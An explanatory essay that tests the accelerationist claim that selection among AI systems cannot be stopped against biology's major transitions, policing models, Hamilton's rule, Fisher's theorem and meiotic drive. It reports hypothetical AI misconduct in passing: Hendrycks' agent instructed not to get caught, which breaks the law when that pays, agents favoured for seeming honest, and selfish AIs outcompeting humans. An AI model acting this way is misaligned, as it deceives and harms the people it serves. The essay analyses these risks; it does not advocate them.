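# Do major evolutionary transitions show that selection among AI systems can be ended?

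## The claim that selection among AIs cannot be stopped, and the biological reply

A major evolutionary transition is an event in which units that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. The parts competed before they joined, and the larger units now suppress most of that competition. For example, a healthy liver cell does not outbreed its neighbours, and nearly all worker honeybees raise the queen's eggs instead of their own. Biologists have treated these events as a single class since the 1990s. More recently, they have come up in an argument about artificial intelligence.

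Companies keep, copy and build on the AI systems that serve them best, and drop the others. This looks much like natural selection, and some writers expect similar results, including systems that spread well but do little for people. Some accelerationists, who want technology to develop as fast as possible, make the futility claim, which holds that any attempt to stop this selection goes against nature and must fail. Their critics reply that evolution itself has suppressed competition among genes, among cells and among insects, and that every animal now alive is a product of that suppression.

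### The futility claim in its own texts

A Twitter account named Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), in May 2022. Forbes later revealed that Guillaume Verdon was behind the account, and the idea caught on with investors such as Marc Andreessen, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis. Verdon and a colleague set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 list of short points on subjects from thermodynamics to economic policy.

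The list begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Verdon and his colleague take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at doing so. In their view, life copies itself because more copies use up more energy, so evolution is a special case of the physics, and intelligence does the same thing on a shorter timescale. People in turn form what the two call meta-organisms, such as states and corporations, which compete for resources, and capitalism steers resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation. The two writers say that speeding up this whole process follows the "will of the universe".

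Verdon and his colleague then turn to government, arguing that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and think about it with crude models, and that nothing below them can correct their mistakes. In the two writers' view, regulators suppress the system's variance to keep it simple enough to control. They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties the speed of adaptation to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a controlled, static society may do well for a time, but an adaptive one outperforms it on "sufficiently long timescales".

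In the movement's original manifesto, a pseudonymous writer called Swarthy argues more bluntly that nobody can stop the acceleration, so one might as well embrace it. Mother Jones likewise reports that e/acc's followers regard faster profit-driven innovation as "a moral good—and an inevitability". The New Atlantis notes that Verdon and his fellow founder Bayeslord have repeatedly expressed support for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human welfare, but they object to basing the pace of development on fear.

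The English philosopher Nick Land reached a similar conclusion earlier, but he based it on economic feedback rather than thermodynamics. In the 1990s he was a key member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, and Verdon and his colleague credit him with stressing the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land equates capitalism with its own continual destruction and renewal, and treats whatever gets in the way as only a delay, a partial compensation or an inhibition. He dismisses the left-wing version of accelerationism that Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams put forward in 2013, since he thinks capital overturns itself more thoroughly than any revolution could. "Thinking takes time," he wrote in a 2017 essay that Blaze Media quotes, and he suspected that people were running out of it. CounterPunch's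 *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) summarizes his core position as the idea that superintelligent AI is part of the dynamics of technological capitalism and that in the end nobody can stop it.

The claim is still made. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) considers slowing AI down for the sake of the biosphere but rejects the idea, arguing that halting such an evolutionary trajectory is "fundamentally contradictory to the nature of life". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts accelerationism among the current influences on AI development and criticizes it, mainly for its faith in markets. Some heads of leading laboratories express a milder sense of inevitability. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and finds that both present advanced AI as the next step in human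 history, although particular firms and investors chose to build it.

### Impossible, or only a losing move

People who call it futile to stop selection among AIs may mean that nobody can stop it, or that anyone who does will lose because rivals who keep competing will improve faster and take over. Swarthy's manifesto makes the first claim without qualification. The argument about variance makes the second, since a static system has to exist for a while before an adaptive one can overtake it. Accelerationist writing switches between the two claims, often within a page.

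One lasting case of suppressed competition would disprove the claim that suppression is impossible. It would disprove the claim that a system that suppresses competition will lose to its rivals only if the system also did not lose to rivals that allowed competition.

Thermodynamics gives the claim of impossibility less support than Verdon and his colleague suggest. The relation behind England's idea compares a process with the same process run backwards:

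P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts entropy into a plain number. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains the relation with balls rolling on a table. Without friction, a video of the balls is as probable backwards as forwards. With friction, the balls slow down and warm the cloth. The reverse is enormously less likely, because the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat by all pushing the balls in the right direction. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore hard to undo. The relation does not by itself rank two different futures, and it has no term for whether energy flows through cells that compete, as in a film of algae, or through cells that cooperate in one body, as in an oak. Both dissipate sunlight. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and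 the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a critical essay, adds that England's theory is highly speculative, and that Verdon, not England, stretched it to cover companies and capitalism.

The claim that a static society will lose is stronger, because it requires only a rival that carries on, not a cosmic tendency. Its weakness is that Verdon and his colleague compare a "static" society with a changing one, which wins more or less by definition. A system could suppress competition among its parts and still change as a whole. Biology offers a great deal of evidence about whether such a system is possible and whether it can last.

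### Why selection would act on AIs at all

Selection acts on a population when three Darwinian conditions hold, and it stops if any one of them is missing. The members must differ from one another (variation), their copies or offspring must resemble them (heredity), and some must leave more copies or offspring than others because of how they differ (differences in reproduction). DNA is one way to meet these conditions, and a file that people copy and modify is another.

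A small difference in how often AI agents are copied is enough for one type to become dominant. Suppose that one agent in a hundred belongs to a type that users copy 10 per cent more often than the rest in each round of adoption. The ratio of this type to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. After about 48 rounds the favoured type makes up half the population, and after about 48 more it makes up 99 per cent. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. The result is the same whether users prefer the agent because it is more honest or because it is better at seeming honest.

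Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development is moving toward the conditions for natural selection. He expects businesses to adapt agents to different tasks under looser or tighter rules, which supplies variation. Companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones, so successful traits are passed on and some designs spread while others vanish. To illustrate the danger, he describes one firm that orders its agent never to break the law and another that orders its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom use its extra freedom, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable, and this advantage adds up over many rounds of copying. Since software can go through a generation in minutes or less, millions of AI generations might pass in a human lifetime.

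Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will likely be selfish, with no motive to cooperate with humans. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. This is close to the accelerationists' claim about losing, but Hendrycks does not draw their conclusion. He thinks people can counter the process, and proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation.

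Hendrycks argues from incentives, with the help of openly fictional stories. His argument shows that selection could act on AIs, but it does less to establish how strong that selection would be compared with the deliberate choices of developers, who for now decide which models to train and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Anticipating the appeal to biology, he grants that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but denies that AI development resembles the ants' situation. He and a more hopeful reader of evolution therefore disagree about what made the ants' situation special.

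### Levels, relatives and transitions

The Darwinian conditions can hold at more than one level at once. Cells in a body differ, pass their differences to their daughter cells, and divide at different rates. Bodies also differ, have offspring that resemble them, and vary in how many offspring they leave. Biologists call the cells lower-level units and the body a higher-level unit, and they distinguish selection within groups from selection between groups. The two can act in opposite directions. A cell that divides without restraint leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours, but it makes the body sick, so the body leaves fewer offspring.

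A cheat is a lower-level unit that increases its own reproduction in a way that harms the whole. Cancer cells are cheats, and so is a worker bee that lays her own eggs and leaves the rest of the hive to feed them. Policing is any action by the other members or the whole that removes the gain from cheating.

How much the parts have to fight over depends largely on relatedness, written r, which measures how much likelier than chance two individuals are to share a gene. If Q is the probability that the two share it, and q the probability that two random members of the population do, then

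r = (Q − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose random pairs share a certain gene variant with probability 0.6 and full siblings share it with probability 0.8. Then the siblings' relatedness, r, is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or one half. Clones share the variant with probability 1, so their r is 1 however common the variant is. Strangers have an r of zero. A cell that gives up its own reproduction to help a clone loses nothing genetically, because the clone passes on the same genes. A cell that does so for an unrelated partner gets no such genetic compensation.

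The idea of a major transition comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed eight in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

| Before | After | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Unlike partners |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Unlike partners |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as genes, proteins as enzymes | Nobody; a division of labour between molecules |
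| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (complex cells with a nucleus) | Unlike partners |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Two parents, usually unrelated |
| Single-celled protists | Animals, plants and fungi | Kin |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not reproduce | Kin |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Kin and strangers |

The major transitions on the list differ in kind. The step from RNA to DNA changed how life stores information but did not create a new whole out of former rivals, and the same is partly true of language. Szathmáry removed sex from the list when he revised the theory in 2015. Several features do recur, however. Smaller units come together and specialise, and they often lose the ability to reproduce alone. From the start, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also stressed that the smaller units are not fully suppressed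 and can still disrupt the larger one. Their biological examples were cancer and meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than the usual half of eggs or sperm. Their example for human societies was the coup d'état.

The last column of the table separates two kinds of transition, which the biologist David Queller named fraternal and egalitarian. In fraternal transitions, such as the origin of animals, the members are kin. They are much alike and share most or all of their genes, so some can give up reproduction and still have their genes passed on. In egalitarian transitions, unlike partners each bring something the other lacks. The eukaryotic cell began when one simple cell took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with usable energy. Neither partner could leave reproduction to the other, and avoiding conflict depended on their having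 to reproduce together. The distinction matters for AI because a thousand copies of one model look like kin, while models from rival firms look like unlike partners at best.

### How the biological reply took shape

The reply grew out of an argument among bloggers and their readers. In 2014 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about competitions that nobody wants but nobody can leave. Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whom Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for the competition. In one of his examples, rats live on an island with plenty of food and time for art. Once they have filled the island, a sect that gives up art to forage loses fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and cancer. Those who sacrifice some other value for a competitive edge prosper,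 and the rest must do the same or disappear. In the end everyone has lost the value and no one's relative position has changed.

Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination all hold the process back for now, but Alexander expected technology to weaken these restraints. He wrote with Land in mind and accepted much of Land's diagnosis, including that a society that withdraws from the competition still has to face outsiders who keep competing. He rejected Land's advice to go along with the process. He hoped instead for a single superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to end the competition for good.

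Some of the replies did not involve biology. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objected that Alexander assumed people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness could win if they were 95 per cent selfish. A reader made the biological reply in a short comment, writing that Alexander's argument proves too much. The cells of early multicellular organisms could also have gained by sacrificing the common good, so by his reasoning these organisms should inevitably have reverted to microbes, but multicellular organisms exist.

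Other readers in the same discussion were less sure that this settled anything. One pointed out that cancer is exactly such a reversion, and that after an immense stretch of time evolution has still not produced an immune system that reliably prevents it. The same reader took some comfort in the fact that animals have flourished anyway, since a tumour may kill one body but others much like it live on. That comfort does not extend to Alexander's own solution, because a world with one all-powerful guardian would be like a world with only one body, where a single failure would be final. Another reader remarked that a multicellular organism does not serve the values of its cells, and that in this comparison people may be the cells.

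These objections do not restore the general argument that the first comment disputed, because bodies hold together long enough to reproduce. But they limit what the example can support, because biological suppression is imperfect and relies on redundancy.

Alexander himself wrote the most hopeful version of the reply. In his 2015 fable *The Goddess of Everything Else*, the Goddess of Cancer fills the mud with creatures that know only how to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival shows them flowers and dolphins. The creatures long for these but cannot disobey their maker, so the rival shows them that they can obey by joining together. Single cells join into bodies, one becoming an eye and another a neuron, and the bodies spread to new islands and multiply far beyond the cells that stayed behind. Later, animals join into packs and hives, and tribes into civilisations. After each union,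 the Goddess of Cancer strikes back by causing tumours, theft from the common store and coups within the new wholes, and by making the wholes fight one another.

The biology is fairly sound for a story. Cooperation spreads because cooperators outbreed loners, cheats never fully disappear, and competition continues among the larger units. In the last round, however, the second goddess announces that she has worn away the creatures' old nature altogether, and they go out to the stars with no drive to multiply or conquer. The earlier unions all succeeded by competing better, but this final step ends competition at every level, which no major transition in the history of life has done.

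Others, including the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, have since carried the transitions over to AI in earnest. As an argument, the reply has five premises:

1. Selection acts wherever variation, heredity and differences in reproduction occur together, whatever the units consist of.
2. The ancestors of today's genes, cells and social insects met these conditions as independent competitors.
3. Genomes, bodies and colonies now hold competition among those units down, and many lineages have kept this up for a very long time.
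4. These wholes have not lost out to rivals whose parts go on competing freely.
5. AIs are subject to selection for the same reasons as genes, cells and insects, so what stopped competition among those units could stop it among AIs.

The third premise contradicts the general claim that selection cannot be stopped, and the fourth bears on the claim about losing. Both premises concern competition among the parts of a whole. Bodies still compete with other bodies, and colonies with other colonies, so an accelerationist can accept the first four premises and answer that selection has only moved up a level. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. One difference between cells and AIs is that cells in a body cannot redesign themselves, whereas Hendrycks expects AIs to copy their own code and edit it as easily as any other program.

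People who make the biological reply also draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The weakest is that selection among AIs can be suppressed. A few good examples are enough to support this, provided the fifth premise holds for at least one arrangement of AIs that people could build.

A bolder conclusion is that we should expect suppression, so competing AIs will tend to join into cooperative wholes over time, as cells did. This seems plausible from the fable, where unions follow one another as if on a schedule. But successful cases cannot support the conclusion, because most failed attempts left no descendants to study. Estimating how likely suppression is would require knowing how often it arose among the lineages that had the opportunity, and what the successful ones had in common.

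The biological reply's boldest conclusion is that suppressing selection among AIs would be good. This risks repeating the accelerationists' mistake. Truthdig faults Verdon for inferring what ought to happen from what the universe supposedly tends to do. Someone who wants to end selection among AIs because evolution ended it among cells makes the same kind of inference to reach the opposite conclusion, and also has not considered what life is like for the cells.

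## How selection between groups can overrule selection within them

A body holds together only if selection among bodies outweighs selection among the cells inside them. In the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that selection among the larger units was stronger, and explained traits as being for the good of the species. Around mid-century they realized that what helps an individual can harm its group, so a trait can spread inside a group while the group declines. In 1972 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published a way to weigh the two levels of selection against each other.

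### The Price equation

Take a population that consists of equal-sized groups, each with some cooperators and some cheats. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, w the average number of offspring that a member of the group leaves, and w̄ the average for the whole population. From one generation to the next, the cooperators' share of the whole population changes by

ΔP = Cov(w, p) / w̄ + E(w × Δp) / w̄

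The term Cov(w, p), the covariance between a group's output and its share of cooperators, measures selection between groups. It is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring, and zero if all groups have the same share.

The other part measures selection within groups. Δp is the cooperators' share among a group's offspring minus their share among the parents, so it is negative if cheats outbreed cooperators inside the group. E is the average over all groups, and the factor w gives productive groups more weight because they supply more of the next generation.

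The biologist Steven Frank gives the equation for groups of this kind in *The Price Equation Program* (2018). In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), he derives it from little more than the definition of an average. He also points out that one can apply the equation again to its within-group part. A colony is a group of bodies and a body is a group of cells, so the same split works for any number of nested levels.

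The equation is always true because it follows from definitions, and some biologists think this makes it empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The equation identifies the two quantities to compare but not their values, and Gardner sees no reason to expect in advance that either level will dominate.

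### Two groups of ten

Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with nine cooperators and one cheat, the other with one cooperator and nine cheats. Cooperators produce something that benefits everyone in their group, but doing so leaves them with one fewer offspring each. In a group where a share p are cooperators, a cooperator has 4p offspring on average and a cheat has 1 + 4p. A cheat therefore always has more offspring than the cooperators in its group.

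| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly cheats | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' share before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.28 |
| Offspring per cheat | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.72 |
| All cooperators' offspring | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| All cheats' offspring | 4.6 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| Cooperators' share after | 87.6% | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises from 50 to 65.6 per cent in the whole population. The cooperative group leaves 37 offspring and the other leaves 13, so most of the next generation comes from the group with more cooperators. In the Price equation, selection between groups adds 19.2 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within groups subtracts 3.6.

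The result depends on the difference between the groups. If both groups start with five cooperators and five cheats, and each cooperator leaves two offspring while each cheat leaves three, the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The groups are equally productive, so selection between them contributes nothing, and selection within them causes the whole fall.

If policing equalises reproduction within each of the original groups, every member of the cooperative group leaves 3.7 offspring and every member of the other leaves 1.3. Cooperators then produce 34.6 of the 50 offspring, or 69.2 per cent. Selection within groups is now zero, and the gain of 19.2 percentage points from selection between groups remains.

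Policing adds only 3.6 points in one generation, but the effect builds up. Suppose both groups keep growing by the same rules and never mix. Without policing, the cooperators' overall share reaches about 78.5 per cent after three generations, because the cooperative group makes up more and more of the population. But cheats keep gaining inside that group, and after eight generations cooperators are a minority even there. With policing, the shares inside the groups stay fixed and the overall share climbs toward 90 per cent. It can't go higher because equal reproduction also protects the cheat in the cooperative group.

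Groups without policing can escape this decline by regularly breaking up and re-forming, but only if cooperators keep ending up mostly with other cooperators.

### Hamilton's rule

Relatedness measures how much cooperators are grouped with other cooperators. In the original example, two members drawn at random from the same group (the same individual can be drawn twice) are of the same type with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for two drawn from the whole population. Relatedness is therefore r = (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. When both groups are half cooperators, r is zero.

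The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s how much relatedness cooperation needs. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a cooperative trait if

rb > c

where c is what the trait costs its bearer and b is the benefit that comes from the partners' having it. In the example c is 1 and b is 4, so cooperators gain if r is above one quarter. Two groups with 75 and 25 per cent cooperators have an r of exactly one quarter, and there the cooperators' overall share stays at 50 per cent.

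Hamilton's rule and the two-level Price equation describe the same selection. Gardner derives the rule from Price's equation by separating the effect of an individual's own trait on its reproduction from the effect of its partners' traits. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rearranges the same quantities into (b − c)r for selection between groups and −c(1 − r) for selection within them. In the example, these terms are 1.92 and −0.36, in the same proportion as the 19.2 points gained and the 3.6 lost. As r approaches 1, selection within groups disappears.

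Biologists argued for decades over whether kinship or group selection explained altruism, but Gardner thinks they had little to disagree about. Most biologists accept that the two approaches are formally equivalent, according to the review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016), although the number of dissenters has grown. Under both approaches, cooperation that lowers the cooperator's own fitness evolves only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

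### When policing pays

Policing can also suppress cheats, but it reduces the fitness of the individuals who do it, so it is not obvious why selection would favour them. Frank proposed an answer in *Nature* in 1995 and explained it more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996) and *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003).

In Frank's model each individual has two traits. Its competitiveness, z, is its effort to take a larger share of the group's resources. Its policing, a, is its contribution to stopping such efforts by everyone. With z̄ and ā for the group averages, the individual's fitness in the 2003 version is

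w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The individual's own policing reduces its vigour at a rate c, and its competing reduces it at a rate d, leaving 1 − ca − dz. The bracket with z/z̄ is its share of the group's resources. Because of policing, members split a fraction ā of these evenly, and they get the rest in proportion to how hard they compete. The last bracket is the group's total output, which falls as unpoliced competition increases.

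Without policing, and if competing costs the individual nothing, selection brings competitiveness to

z* = 1 − r

In this model, clones do not compete at all. An individual counts as part of its own group, so ten strangers have an r of one tenth, and their competitiveness settles at 0.9. Each member's fitness is then 1 − z*, or r, so the strangers waste nine tenths of what they could have produced, much as herders lose output when each overgrazes a common pasture.

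Suppose that a rare mutant in such a population does a small amount of policing, δ. Some of its group share the mutation, so the average level of policing in the group is rδ. The mutant's fitness is

(1 − cδ) × [1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r)] = r × (1 − cδ) × [1 + (1 − r)δ]

Everyone else in the population has fitness r. The mutant does better if the other two factors multiply to more than 1, and for small δ this requires

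r < 1 − c

Policing therefore spreads more easily where relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so there is little competition left for policing to remove. Among strangers, competition has ruined the group and left each member with so little that a small improvement is a large relative gain. For example, suppose full policing reduces a member's fitness by 10%, before counting the benefit of less competition. At a relatedness of 0.25, a full policer has a fitness of about 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the rest of the population. At 0.95, its fitness is about 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the rest.

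This result depends partly on Frank's assumption that what an individual loses by policing is proportional to its group's output, so it loses very little in a badly damaged group. If the mutant instead lost a fixed cδ whatever the state of its group, policing would spread only when r(1 − r) > c. With c = 0.1, relatedness would have to be between about 0.11 and 0.89. At lower relatedness, too little of the benefit returns to the individual that polices. El Mouden, West and Gardner reach a similar conclusion in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (2010). When they drop the assumption that individuals lose less by policing in selfish groups, selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. Full policing does not evolve when they drop the assumption that policing fully repairs the damage from selfishness.

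Even in Frank's model, policing can suppress competition without making members less competitive. If competing does not itself reduce a member's fitness, competitiveness rises toward (1 − r) / r as policing nears completeness. At a relatedness of 0.25 this is 3, compared with 0.75 without policing. Members put increasing effort into getting around the controls, and the group would collapse if policing suddenly stopped. Frank compares this to bringing deep-sea fish, which have high internal pressure, to the surface. Competitiveness stays lower if competing does reduce fitness, because most of the effort is wasted under strong policing.

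Small differences in resources also have a large effect on who does the policing. In one of Frank's examples, half the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average and half have 7.5 per cent less. The half with more resources does twice the average amount of policing and the other half does none, but everyone ends up with the same fitness.

Policing is harder to explain when its benefits come later. A member who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others shares the benefit without making the sacrifice. Frank models this with groups that expel cheats after one round and then go through another. Cooperators who make a sacrifice to expel cheats gain later from living in a group with fewer of them, which partly offsets the free riders' advantage. In a large group of strangers, however, each individual receives only a small part of that gain.

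### Removing the Darwinian conditions

Policing in Frank's model works on differences in reproduction, but a group can also suppress selection among its members by removing variation or heredity. An equation that animal breeders use, which Frank connects to Price's, puts the three conditions side by side:

R = β × V × h²

R is how much a trait changes in one generation because of selection. V is the trait's variance, and h² is its heritability, the fraction of that variance that parents pass on. β is how much an individual's relative reproduction changes with each additional unit of the trait. These three factors correspond to variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. R is their product, so selection stops if any one of them is zero.

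In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from Richard Lewontin's 1985 statement of the Darwinian conditions. He uses the term "de-Darwinization" for the process by which a larger unit weakens these conditions among its parts. The methods that have evolved for doing this fall roughly into the following groups.

| Condition removed | Method | Example |
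|---|---|---|
| Variation | Start each new whole from identical or nearly identical parts | Bodies that grow from a single cell |
| Heredity | Keep changes in most parts from reaching the next whole | Animals that set aside their egg and sperm cells early |
| Differences in reproduction | Equalise the parts' reproduction, or cut its link to competitive effort | Fair division of chromosomes; insect workers that eat one another's eggs; hosts that pass on their microbes at random |

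The second row is the least clear-cut. A mutant liver cell passes its traits to its daughter cells, so selection can act inside that body and produce a tumour. The mutation dies with the body because liver cells do not become eggs or sperm. One could equally well count this as removing the liver cell's chance of long-term reproduction.

These methods last for different reasons. Mutation keeps creating new variation, so starting from one cell works only if every generation does it. Policing has to continue for as long as cheats would gain without it. Random transmission removes the reward for competing and, given time, may lead microbes to stop investing in competition. But Frank notes that the host gains nothing until the microbes have changed, so selection favours a host that randomises transmission only if competition among groups of hosts is strong enough over the time this takes.

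Suppressing competition among the parts also helps the larger units meet the Darwinian conditions. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, point out that methods of settling conflict make fitness more heritable at the level of the group. For example, of the two groups of ten, the one with 10 per cent cooperators has only 3.1 per cent cooperators among its offspring if there is no policing. With policing, the share stays at 10 per cent, so groups resemble their parent groups and selection can act on the differences between them. *Evolutionary Connectionism* similarly describes how losing independent reproduction suppresses fitness differences at one level and may allow heritable ones to arise at a higher level.

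De-Darwinization is a matter of degree. The online reference entry *De-Darwinization* quotes Godfrey-Smith as writing that collectives "tend to partly de-Darwinize their parts". He compares collectives by how narrow a bottleneck they pass through, how far they separate the parts that reproduce from those that don't, and how integrated they are. People rank high on all three. Oaks resemble people in important ways that buffalo herds do not.

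### Fisher's theorem and the need for variance

The accelerationists' argument against regulators who suppress variance rests on a theorem that the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and his colleague interpret the theorem as describing how fast average fitness changes.

For forty years most geneticists also read the theorem as a claim about the total change in average fitness, and many concluded that it held only under very special conditions. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that Fisher meant only the part of the change that natural selection causes directly, with all other conditions held fixed. Those conditions include the climate, crowding, rival species and the genes of everyone else in the population. Selection improves a species' fit to the conditions of a moment ago, but it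 may also have changed those conditions. Price therefore thought average fitness "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

In the groups with five cooperators and five cheats, for example, cooperators leave two offspring and cheats three, so the average is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25. Cheats then rise to 60 per cent. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the average would rise by 0.1 to 2.6, and Fisher's theorem describes this part of the change. But because there are fewer cooperators to benefit from, cooperators now leave 1.6 offspring and cheats 2.6, and the true average falls to 2.2. Both types are worse off, even though selection had plenty of variance to act on.

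The accelerationists have a stronger case about speed. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a modern version of the theorem for any kind of self-replicating entity, in which the variance in fitness determines how fast the mix of types changes. If no type reproduces faster than another, selection cannot change the mix. The theorem would apply to AI agents as much as to bacteria, but it does not imply that the change benefits the group or anyone outside it.

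Fisher's theorem also applies to one population at a time, whose members can be cells, bodies or colonies. In the original two groups of ten, the variance in fitness among all twenty individuals is 1.53. Differences within the groups account for 0.09 of this and differences between the groups for 1.44. Policing removes only the 0.09. Likewise, a body can suppress nearly all variance in reproduction among its cells while bodies still differ from one another, so the population of bodies can adapt.

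Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, derives a version of Fisher's theorem for groups. Natural selection raises the average fitness of groups by exactly their genetic variance in fitness, but only if there is no selection within the groups. Otherwise, natural selection may favour traits that make groups less fit. Gardner concludes that groups will look designed to maximise their own fitness only if something such as clonality or the repression of competition almost completely eliminates selection within them.

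This conflicts with how Verdon and his colleague use the theorem. Besides competition among existing states and corporations, they look forward to an archipelago of "network states" that have different forms of government and compete for members and capital. Gardner's result implies that selection among such bodies would work best for the bodies' own benefit if competition inside each one were weak. A firm that stopped its AI agents from competing with one another to be copied could still differ from other firms and win customers from them or lose customers to them.

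Suppressing competition among the parts can slow improvement. A liver does not evolve better cells during an animal's lifetime by letting the fastest-growing ones take over, so selection can improve liver cells only through whole animals, over many generations. An accelerationist could fairly object that rules against competition among AIs would close off one source of improvement, and that competition between firms might replace it only slowly. The objection would be stronger for a single whole with no rivals, because there would be no variance between wholes either. But these are claims about the speed of adaptation under particular arrangements, and Fisher's theorem does not establish that suppressing variance among the parts must stop the whole from adapting.

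The theorem does not support the hope of ending selection altogether. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) holds that after a transition, selection acts on the new higher-level unit and no longer on its parts individually. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) compares the levels of life to nested Russian dolls, with heritable differences in fitness among honeybee colonies, among the bees in each colony and among the cells of each bee. The second description fits better with the persistence of cancer. On both accounts, selection still acts on the colonies, and in the example of the policed groups, the cooperators' whole gain comes from one group outbreeding the other by 37 to 13.

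## Genes: fair meiosis and the suppression of drive

A genome is also a group whose members could compete. A mouse has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, but puts only one of them into each egg or sperm. If the two copies differ, they compete for that place. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy a 50 per cent chance.

### What a fair draw removes

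Suppose a male mouse carries two versions of a gene and has ten offspring. Each version ends up in about five of them, and can do better only by helping the mouse have more offspring. The same is true of all his other genes. A version that damaged sperm at random would gain nothing, because half of the damaged sperm would carry it.

Damage pays only if it falls on the sperm that lack the gene responsible. Biologists call a gene that biases the draw in its own favour a meiotic driver. Suppose a driver gets into a share (1 + t)/2 of its carrier's offspring instead of one half, and the carrier has a fraction c fewer offspring. A rare driver then spreads if

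(1 + t)(1 − c) > 1

A driver that gets into 95 per cent of offspring has a t of 0.9, so it can spread even if its carriers lose up to 47 per cent of their offspring.

Drivers can also bias egg formation, because only one of the four products of female meiosis becomes an egg. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of chromosome 10 in maize with extra blocks of DNA that motor proteins can pull on. The proteins quickly drag this chromosome to the side of the cell that will become the egg, and the variant gets into 70 to 83 per cent of offspring.

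### The t haplotype in mice

The t haplotype of house mice is a block of 30 to 40 million DNA letters on chromosome 17. Geneticists have studied it since 1927, and *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* puts its probable age at 1.5 to 2 million years. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome passes the t to at least 90 per cent of his offspring, sometimes 99 per cent, while a female passes it to the usual half.

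The block contains both a poison and an antidote. The poison comes from several genes, called distorters, which are active early in sperm production and whose products affect all of the male's sperm. They disrupt the control of SMOK, an enzyme that sperm need to beat their tails properly. The antidote comes from another gene, the responder, which makes an altered form of SMOK late in sperm production. This altered SMOK stays in the cells that made it, where it partly restores normal swimming.

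The male still produces equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. According to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, however, those without the t beat their tails vigorously but make little progress. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* points out that the t sperm swim no better than the sperm of a male without the driver. The t sperm therefore win only because the same male's other sperm swim badly.

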